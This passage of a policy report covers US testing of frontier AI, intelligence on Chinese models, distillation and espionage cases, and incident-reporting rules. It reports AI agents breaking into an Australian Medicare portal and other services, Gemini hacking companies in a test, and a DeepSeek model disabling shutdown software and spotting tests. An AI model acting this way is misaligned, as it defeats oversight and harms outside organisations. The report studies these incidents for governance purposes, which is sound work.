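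The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding independent assessors to the American system. The assessors would be federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The assessors would help with technical errors, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the NSA.

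Splitting the testing between the NSA and a civilian body seems better than giving it all to one of them. The NSA can run the few tests that need secret information, and the civilian body can do the rest and publish enough for others to check its work. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target, and this risk would remain wherever the testing is done.

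### The halt in public reports

In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, attributes this to several people familiar with the matter. NIST still published the joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

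In November, an Associated Press article, also published by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research and that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The second claim comes from two former government officials who spoke anonymously. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics told the Associated Press they feared officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. That argument has some merit, because a finding is no use if nobody with power reads it. The article gives no example of a changed finding, but without published reports, outsiders have nothing to compare with the companies' own results and would be unlikely to notice a change.

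Agencies can publish a conclusion while withholding the dangerous details. On December 2, the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that the agencies did not say which systems were affected. Naming them might have helped attackers, but without the names a bank can't tell from the statement whether its own systems are affected, and outsiders can't test the agencies' reassurance.

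The administration is relying more on auditors that the companies hire. The six companies in the White House's voluntary AI accord agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January.

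Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies set up their own evaluations. One answer is that government testers can use secret knowledge of attackers and weapons that private auditors lack. They also don't depend on fees from the AI company, which can limit what private auditors see or stop using them.

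## Intelligence on foreign AI and on theft of models

Government testers can ask OpenAI for an unreleased model, but a laboratory in Beijing has little reason to agree to such a request. American agencies therefore have to learn about foreign AI much as they learn about foreign missiles, by piecing together incomplete evidence. AI is easier to study in one respect, because several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and test those models.

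### From a question to an estimate

An intelligence question should be narrow enough that later events could prove the answer wrong. "Is China catching up in AI?" is too broad, because people may mean chips, models, robots or sales. A better question, using an invented company called Laboratory X, is whether the company will have a model by the end of June 2027 that completes UK AISI's 32-step network attack in at least half of its attempts. An official deciding how quickly hospitals must repair their systems could use the answer.

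Analysts start with open sources, such as technical papers, prices, licence terms and government rules, but these have large gaps. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 model releases from nine large Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 31, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). SemiAnalysis warns that the companies may have run tests without publishing the results. Chinese models must pass a government review before release, according to The Standard's *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts*, so Beijing presumably has results that outsiders lack.

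Chinese researchers fill a little of the gap. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, tested a DeepSeek model released in October 2026 and found that, when warned of an imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* also reports that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

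Secret sources, such as intercepted messages and people inside a company, matter most for models that nobody outside the company has seen. But people may exaggerate even in private messages, and the analyst has to ask whether the speaker saw the test results or only heard about them.

The analyst then has to infer what the unreleased models can do from the released ones. If Laboratory X has usually released its models about three months after finishing them, its best internal model is probably about three months ahead of its public one. This estimate will be wrong if the company has changed its release habits, so the analyst also needs evidence of whether it has.

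### Writing down likelihood and confidence

*Analytic Standards*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that applies to all US intelligence agencies, gives analysts two sets of seven terms for probability and strongly encourages them not to mix the sets.

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
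| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence is how well the evidence and reasoning support the judgement. The directive forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

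Suppose a draft reads: "We believe with moderate confidence that Laboratory X might soon have a model that can attack company networks." "Might" is not one of the permitted terms, "soon" has no date, and nobody could say afterwards whether the model had met the description. A version that follows the standard would be:

"By June 30, 2027, Laboratory X is unlikely to have a model that completes UK AISI's 32-step attack in at least half of its attempts. We have low confidence in this judgement because our evidence about the laboratory's unreleased models comes from one source."

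"Unlikely" here means a chance of 20–45%, which is high enough to justify some preparation. An official who took it to mean one in twenty would seriously underestimate the risk. In a CIA survey, *Def of Estimative Expressions*, policy offices consistently gave such phrases lower probabilities than intelligence analysts did, and there was no satisfactory agreement on what "possible", "might" or "we believe" meant. Printing the percentages next to the word would prevent much of this misunderstanding.

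ODNI also wants analysts to consider alternative explanations and to say what would change their minds. If a new public model completed the attack three times in ten, analysts would have good reason to raise their estimate for Laboratory X.

### What NSPM-11 asks of the Director of National Intelligence

Section 4(e) of NSPM-11 directs the DNI to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens US national security, economic security or competitiveness. This intelligence covers foreign uses of AI, foreign AI rules and the whole "technology stack", which the White House defines as everything from chips and data centres to models and applications. The Secretary of State, in consultation with the DNI, must develop a strategy for working with allies on these threats and sharing findings with them.

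Most of the neighbouring tasks have deadlines of 90 or 120 days, but section 4(e) has no deadline and doesn't call for a public report. It is also hard to check whether the work has been prioritised, because the memorandum doesn't specify what should get less attention.

Public statements show that intelligence leaders are paying attention to the subject. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said in June that tracking new technologies was his highest priority, "right up there with China", according to The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*. Jay Clayton, then the nominee for Director of National Intelligence, argued in July that the agencies must focus more on AI and on China's economic challenge, as IANS's *Trump Intelligence nominee puts China's economic challenge, AI in focus* (2026) reports. These statements don't reveal how many analysts work on foreign AI or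 what they have found.

Since October, Clayton has also run much of the administration's domestic AI policy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that Clayton's task force is focusing on how to use current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. This work leaves him less time for his other duties and puts some pressure on his analysts, because their boss now has AI policies to defend and ODNI's standards forbid them to shape an assessment to support a policy.

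### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. CAISI later found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking also lagged behind American models on those tasks, though it improved on earlier open-weight models.

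The most detailed evaluation is of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) tested in April on nine benchmarks and judged to be about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months. Part of the gap between the models looks like this:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles | 71% | 32% |
| Rewriting software in another language (private test) | 78% | 44% |
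| Abstract reasoning (semi-private test) | 79% | 46% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99% | 96% |

To combine such scores, CAISI treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. It assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between a model's ability (θ) and a task's difficulty (δ):

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

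V4 Pro's results convert to 800 points and GPT-5.5's to 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag deserves more trust than DeepSeek's figure because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some private questions. But the estimate gives equal weight to five subjects. More weight on mathematics would shrink the lag and more weight on hacking would increase it, so an agency worried about cyber attack shouldn't rely on the eight-month figure. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only part of the test and limited the computing effort, while a well-funded attacker might use more.

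These evaluations can also correct first impressions. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it tied with GPT-5.6 Sol in a popular text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). A week later, K3 scored 32% on building exploits in the joint British and American assessment. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). NIST reports that K3 did not gain full control of its target in any of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. K3 still completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts.

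K3's overall cyber score is less well supported than V4 Pro's eight-month figure because it comes from a single benchmark about flaws in one piece of browser software. The testers could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by someone who worked on AI diplomacy at the State Department, criticises the programme mainly for being slow. It says CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. He wants the tests to support restrictions on Chinese models, so he has a reason to stress the models' flaws, but his complaint about delay comes from direct experience.

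These tests reveal little about unreleased models. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec says in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that the real gap between American and Chinese models may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. American companies also have unreleased models, so the uncertainty applies to both countries. Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to Chinese models, according to The Standard, so American agencies may soon have even less to test. Testers would keep the weights they had already downloaded, but these would soon be out of date.

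### Copying the weights or learning from the answers

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. He can then use and retrain it as freely as he could an open model. But he needs enough chips to run it, and he can't learn how to build the next model from the weights alone.

A company can distill a stronger model without a break-in by sending that model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Distillation becomes a security problem when a rival does it without permission, because the copy can gain some of the original's abilities without its safeguards.

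Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, a number a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. Anthropic connected the accounts through network addresses, payment patterns and other data, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges*. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

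In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of distilling U.S. companies' models and called distillation the core of the accused companies' AI strategy (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". If they used "likely" in its standard sense, they see a 20–45% chance that the government was unaware. Saying that the government knew is also a much weaker claim than saying that it directed the companies.

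Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that the White House also accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Moonshot would have had little time to do this, since Washington had forced Fable 5 offline on June 12 and it was still unavailable on June 30, but that doesn't rule out the claim.

### What the company sees and what investigators see

Companies and agencies each hold part of the evidence of theft, much as they do with misuse. A company can notice that thousands of accounts behave like one customer, but it can't see what happened to the answers afterwards. Counter-intelligence officers may know which foreign official is meeting an engineer without knowing which files or answers would help a rival.

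A spying case from autumn 2026 shows how information from companies and governments can be combined. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes how OpenAI staff found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, about two days after it was planted. Camera footage showed one of the company's engineers near the room on several dates, but the device's recordings were encrypted. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) adds prosecutors' claims that he was in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought his family's plane tickets. OpenAI probably could not have learned this by itself, and investigators might never have looked at him if staff had not found the recorder. These are allegations, and they concern eavesdropping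 rather than the theft of model weights.

An earlier case also began when a company noticed an employee's uploads. In 2024, prosecutors accused a Google engineer of copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI data centres while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, he allegedly copied the files through a notes application and turned them into PDFs to avoid detection. Google confronted him about some uploads but seems to have accepted his explanation at first, since the FBI became involved only after he had resigned and the company had learned of his start-up.

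Even the combined evidence doesn't show how much the stolen material helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Only the rival's training records would show this. If Chinese progress slowed after American companies blocked distillation, that would be some evidence that distillation had helped. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that access to chips tightened at about the same time, so analysts would struggle to separate the two causes.

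NSPM-11 calls for partnerships with companies, partly to prevent such theft. These may include sharing threat intelligence and helping to vet staff.

### Warning of a sudden advance

Strategic warning means telling leaders about a major change early enough for them to act. An analyst could watch for signs of such a change in foreign AI, though each sign also has a more ordinary explanation.

| Sign | What it might mean | Ordinary explanation |
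|---|---|---|
| A laboratory stops publishing its weights | It has a model worth hiding | It wants to charge for access, or its government is retaliating over trade |
| It suddenly obtains many more chips | It is training a much larger model | It has more customers |
| Its distillation traffic falls sharply | It no longer needs American answers | It has found a better-hidden route |
| Its new model does far better on private tests | It has a new training method | The questions leaked |

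Several signs from independent sources would be much more useful than one. For example, Zhipu, the maker of the GLM models, reportedly delayed its releases in November because it had less access to chips. An analyst watching only the release dates might have thought the company was hiding something.

Analysts without a technical background can miss an advance that first appears in a dull-looking paper about training models more cheaply. They can also overrate an advance by relying on familiar quantities. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* gives the example of electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power can't replace the advanced chips that Chinese laboratories lack. Similarly, a few famous researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions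 in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

### Do agencies underrate China, or does rivalry inflate it?

Those who think agencies underrate foreign progress can point to slow testing and hidden models. They also argue that benchmarks measure the wrong thing. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster. On this view, a country with weaker models could still be more dangerous.

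Qian argues the opposite. She says Americans keep believing that China is about to win, although evaluations have consistently shown that its models are behind, and that they mistake ambitions for achievements. The intelligence agencies' own 2026 threat assessment warns that Beijing aims to displace the United States as AI leader by 2030, but that is evidence of little beyond the aim itself. American officials also have reasons to stress the race. When prosecutors announced the OpenAI arrest, Clayton said it showed why winning the race mattered, although the suspect's alleged contacts were Saudi.

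For released models, the evidence favours Qian. Estimates of the lag in late 2026 ranged from three to nine months, and Tom's Hardware expected it to grow. But an eight-month lag gives defenders little time before a trailing laboratory reaches the leaders' present level. At the rate of progress UK AISI estimated in February, a laboratory eight months behind can handle cyber tasks about a third as long as the leaders can. For unreleased models, neither side has much public evidence, so any estimate should carry low confidence.

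## How companies and governments exchange threat information

As of late 2026, AI companies and governments still share most threat information voluntarily. Several laws require companies to report serious incidents, or soon will, but they cover very few of the cases that have happened.

### From companies to governments

Most test findings reach the American and British governments through the voluntary agreements that also give government testers access to models. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Federal agencies need the companies' consent to get the same information.

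Companies also mostly decide for themselves whether to report attempts at misuse. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"* reports that Anthropic has disclosed several cases in which scientists in foreign countries used its models for research on dangerous pathogens. A government may know whether a scientist's institute also works for a weapons programme, so such a report could be much more useful to its agencies than to the public.

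Governments learn about some misuse from its victims. Britain's prime minister said the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ASPI's *Anthropic cracks quantum-safe maths — in theory* (2026). Some of that increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

Companies have often been slow to disclose security breaches. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. In other cases, companies disclosed a breakout only after independent researchers had found it, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA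 published incident guidance that recommends ten practices, including notifying the government, but ExecutiveGov notes that all ten are voluntary.

The exchange of information about unreleased abilities seems to have worked better for the cryptography discoveries that US agencies announced in December. OpenAI and Anthropic made these discoveries while testing unreleased models. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* reports that, by their own account, the companies told the US government promptly and have consulted it in detail on what to publish and when. This was an easy case, because neither company had done anything wrong and both would suffer if someone broke the encryption that protects the internet. A company has much less reason to tell the government about an ability that might delay its next product, and Executive Order 14409 doesn't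 require it to.

### What the law requires

| Law | In force | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| Illinois' SB 315 | From January 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
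| EU AI Act | Yes | "Serious incidents" involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay |
| US federal law | No clear duty | – | – |

The definitions in these state laws matter more than the deadlines. California's law counts the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control only if it leads to death or injury. Fischer and Presta say that no breakout so far has clearly met the state laws' definition. New York's shorter deadline will therefore make little difference in cases like those of 2026.

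The European definition is also narrow. It covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count too, but its guidance isn't binding. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI was required to report the attack.

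Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission go beyond a company's first account by requesting documents and information from the developer, and Article 101 lets it fine a developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers. To use these powers, the Commission first has to learn that there is something to ask about. No US agency has a comparable power written for frontier AI.

Definitions are also a problem in American federal proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed framework for not defining "severe risk", the term on which its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability depend. It compared the framework with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks for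 harmonised rules on transparency and accountability. Common rules would spare companies from following several state laws, but they would miss the same incidents as those laws if they copied the states' definition.

### The Medicare case

A breach in Australia shows where delays occur when there is no clear duty to report. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. It tried to get non-public data from a national health institute and failed. It then found a flaw in a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files.

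Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. The government tabled these documents in parliament in November after a senator requested them.

| Australian date, 2026 | What happened | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | – |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after a review of billions of agent runs | 54 |
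| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 29 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's staff see the email | 1 |
| September 15 | They confirm the flaw and tell the national cyber security centre | 4 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 4 |
| September 24 | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 5 |

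The Australian government counts 84 days from the break-in to the email, according to *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* (Tom's Hardware). The table lists 83, probably because the government counts from June 18, the date of the break-in in U.S. time.

News of the breach took 92 days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. For the first 54 days, OpenAI had not recorded the breach. It then knew for at least 29 days before telling Australia, and the Australian government took another 9 days to inform the prime minister's office. A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the delay by about 26 days, but it would not have shortened the first 54 days, which depended on how well OpenAI monitored its own agents.

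OpenAI sent the email to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, said that staff checked it once a day and that it received hoaxes. The email called the matter a "security vulnerability" and explained that a model had used the flaw to read internal files and create a test file. It ended with "Best", and TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* finds the tone far too casual for what had happened. Sending the email to a named contact at the national cyber security centre could have cut several days from the nine that the government took.

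OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. On September 16, before the breach became public, it had published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. The framework puts cases that affect an outside organisation on a "Slow Track", with an initial public notice "as soon as possible". The good reasons for delaying publication until the victim has fixed the flaw don't apply to telling the victim.

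When Albanese announced the breach, he said no personal information was believed at that stage to have been accessed (SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026)). In its apology, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had reached other Australian services, including a Victorian health reporting system for which they had found an exposed access key. On November 10, the government released 18 recommendations, including compulsory reporting of dangerous AI behaviour, according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026). The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

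The 15-day deadline in California's SB 53 would have expired on August 27, two weeks before OpenAI's email. But the law probably didn't apply, because nobody died or was injured. Even if it had, the report would have gone to Californian officials. To receive such reports itself, a foreign government needs either its own law or a promise from the company.

### The reporting system assigned to Emil Michael

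In autumn 2026, the US government learned that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Anthropic had found this and other incidents in late September and reported them to the authorities, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The White House's AI task force responded that notifying the government and repairing the harm were "not optional". UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that officials did not say how they would check compliance or what sanctions they might impose.

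The task force adopted its charter on October 15. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence and a vice chair of the task force, is to build a system through which AI companies give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). By November 12, he had reported progress on national standards for these warnings.

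It is not yet clear whether companies will have to use the system. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, said in October that it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). But the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, and the task force has no statutory authority, as Stan notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). A binding requirement would therefore have to come from Congress or an agency's existing powers. The task force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027.

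For now, companies face a public demand to report immediately without a published definition of what to report. A cautious company might report everything, making the serious cases hard to find, while a less cautious one could wait and argue later that its case didn't count. The NIST, NSA and CISA definition of a control incident would be a reasonable starting point. It doesn't require anyone to get hurt, so it would cover the Medicare breach.

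### From governments to companies

An AI company mainly needs to learn from a government who is trying to misuse or steal its models and which details in a model's answers are dangerous. American agencies have wide discretion over whether to share this information. They sometimes publish warnings, as they did in September about distillation by Chinese companies, but the accused can also learn from a public warning what the agencies have noticed.

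The partnerships with companies in section 4(c) of NSPM-11 are meant to be more regular. They cover sharing threat intelligence, vetting staff, jointly testing systems for weaknesses and securing data centres. Hersman criticises the White House's guidance for focusing on cyber threats and treating the partnerships as ad hoc arrangements. Companies can also volunteer to have the Defense Department scan their systems for software flaws through a new clearinghouse, according to Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026). The scans may help with cyber attacks, but companies won't learn from them which biology questions to worry about.

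An agency can pass on part of a secret in a "tear line" report. The full version is at the top, and below a marked line is a less secret version that the agency can detach and share. For example, if an agency intercepted a call in which a foreign military hacker described using a chatbot to study water pumps, the top part would name the unit and describe the intercept. The part below the line might read: "A state-backed group is using AI models to study the control systems of water pumps. Its accounts often ask about one brand of controller and then about remote access."

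The company could search its records for that pattern without learning about the intercept. But it would lack some information it needs to judge the warning, such as whether the warning rests on one overheard remark or months of surveillance. An agency can provide some of this information by also stating its confidence below the line.

Tear lines work less well for biological and chemical weapons. In the water pump example, the main secret is the source, which the agency can leave out. With a weapon, the secret is often the detail that the company's filter should catch, so a version safe enough to share may contain little more than a general warning about virology. A government scientist could instead mark sample answers as harmless or dangerous, but enough marked samples would reveal the same detail. Some company staff will therefore have to see secret material, at least in this field.

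### Why both sides hold back

Classification would matter less if more company staff had clearance, but clearance is slow to get, and Hersman expects the cleared group to stay small and limited to US citizens. She suggests one-time permissions, which let a person see one piece of information, and rules that lower a document's classification after a set time. Even a cleared engineer can't tell uncleared colleagues why a filter needs changing, so the company also needs managers who will act on a warning without knowing the reason.

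Export-control law can make it safer for a company to stay silent about a dangerous finding than to report it. The law restricts the transfer of information that could help someone build certain weapons, and a company that shares such findings risks civil penalties and criminal liability. A company worried about a model's answer on nerve agents might delete it and tell nobody. This is probably the most harmful of the obstacles, because a rule meant to stop weapons knowledge from spreading ends up keeping a warning from the government. Hersman thinks Congress may need to change some of these rules.

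Competition law is easier to deal with. Rival companies may get into legal trouble if they appear to pool information for their mutual benefit, such as when they will release their models. But the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a 2014 statement that well-designed sharing need not break the law. A central body could also combine anonymised data from the companies, so that they wouldn't see each other's.

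A company may also fear that a frank report will be used as evidence against it. Criminal liability is currently limited because the main US hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and an agent may do something that nobody at the company intended. Companies could still face civil lawsuits, and Australia's recommendations include revising its criminal law. The 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act gives American companies some legal protection when they monitor for attacks and share what they find. As of November, the Act was due to expire in December. At the time, the task force was discussing how to get operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

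Threat information is hard to separate from trade secrets. A useful report on how an AI agent escaped may have to describe the company's monitoring, its training methods or a model that its rivals don't know about. The company then has to trust officials with information that could be very valuable to a competitor, and some of those officials may later work for one.

### Three proposals for a better channel

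Hersman proposes an AI threat fusion centre, a standing office where government and company staff would combine what they know. Two think tanks have proposed arrangements that overlap with hers and would mostly build on existing agencies. Rosen and Covino set out one in *After Mythos*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and CNAS proposed the other.

| | Hersman | Rosen and Covino | CNAS |
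|---|---|---|---|
| Where information meets | A new centre, with its home still to be decided | The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, working with CAISI | CAISI, as lead agency on AI risks |
| What companies would get | Secret intelligence for cleared staff, tear lines for others | Threat reports at suitable levels of secrecy | A place in an information-sharing centre for AI security |
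| How to get companies to share | Protection from liability and a say in running the centre | Voluntary agreements, including tests of internal models | Voluntary sharing, with a plan for compulsion and protection for whistleblowers |

Under Hersman's plan, companies would send the centre patterns of suspicious behaviour, high-risk prompts and answers, findings about what their models can do, and evidence of foreign targeting. They would not send proprietary information or logs that identify users. The government would contribute intelligence, secure rooms and computers for secret tests. The centre would have a core staff of experts with security clearances, some on temporary assignment from companies. The companies and the government would share the costs. Hersman would start with biological threats.

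The centre's firewalls would stop anyone from using its data for punitive regulation or law enforcement, and the centre itself would do no spying or policing. She cites the National Counterterrorism Center, which has written rules for protecting information about Americans, as a legal model. The centre would need nondisclosure and competition-law agreements in place before it opened.

Some of these limits would need careful drafting. The centre can't notice that one person is asking three companies for three parts of the same recipe unless something links the accounts, and that link is hard to provide without identifying the user. A strict ban on using reports for law enforcement might keep the police from acting on a report about a would-be terrorist. Hersman presumably wants the ban to protect the companies, so the rule should state that purpose.

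Protection from liability makes reporting less risky, but companies may still withhold the findings that matter most if they expect them to delay a profitable model. The slow disclosures by Google and OpenAI support this concern. CNAS's plan addresses it best, because it would have compulsory reporting ready in case voluntary sharing failed, and would protect whistleblowers who could reveal what a company had left out. Rosen and Covino's tests of internal models would give the government some evidence of its own.

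Companies might also fear that agencies would punish them for being candid. The June action against Anthropic gave them more reason to fear this, and after the company reported its visa incidents, the task force publicly warned that it would not tolerate delay. OpenAI's report to the EU was followed by an investigation. But staying quiet was also risky, as OpenAI's silence towards Australia led to an inquiry that covered possible offences.

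This objection has become more serious for Rosen and Covino's proposal. Their hub would belong to the Director of National Intelligence, and Clayton now holds that job while leading the task force pressing companies over their incidents. He says he wants "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with them, but he also wants the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat". Hersman's separate centre is better on this point, as long as it isn't placed in Clayton's office. The protection should cover honest and timely reports, but a company that hid an incident for months shouldn't escape the consequences by finally telling the centre.

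Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. Hersman proposes that companies and government run the centre together, which leaves nobody to speak for the public or for the victims of an incident. Australians know about the nine days inside their own government only because a senator asked for the documents. CNAS proposes that a group of agencies report regularly to Congress on AI risks, which would help if the reports included the centre's failures. The centre could also publish how many reports it received, how long they took to arrive and how often companies got something useful back, since none of this would help an attacker.

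## Hiring, clearing and training people who understand the technology

A fusion centre would need cleared AI experts, and American agencies already have too few for their current work. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) interviewed people in government, companies, universities and nonprofits for *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report on bringing in outside experts during a crisis. Several interviewees described shortages, though one thought the national laboratories had more expertise than people realise. The interviews also suggest that nobody in government keeps a full list of cleared AI security specialists, so officials can't say how large the shortage is.

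### Which skills to keep and which to borrow

LawAI sorts the skills into eight groups. It made the list for emergencies and doesn't divide it into permanent and temporary jobs. The last column below shows one way to divide it, based on the principle that an agency should keep the skills it uses every week or needs to judge other people's work.

| Skill group | Typical task | Keep or borrow |
|---|---|---|
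| Foundational research and safety engineering | Finding out why a model behaves as it does | Mostly borrow |
| Model evaluation and red-teaming (playing the attacker) | Designing tests and getting round safeguards | Keep |
| Multi-agent safety | Working out how agents collude | Borrow |
| Engineering, hardware and monitoring | Tracking a model's computer use and shutting it down | Borrow |
| Adversarial defence | Finding hidden triggers in a model, protecting its weights | Keep some |
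| Application security and abuse prevention | Blocking jailbreaks and spotting misuse | Borrow |
| Data integrity and forensics | Tracing tampered training data | Borrow |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Checking a company's controls against standards | Keep |

No agency could employ everyone it might need. In one of LawAI's hypothetical crises, power-grid operators suspect that a hostile state has planted a hidden trigger in the AI system defending the grid, but they can't switch it off without disrupting essential operations. LawAI thinks the response would need six of the eight groups, as well as people who understand power grids.

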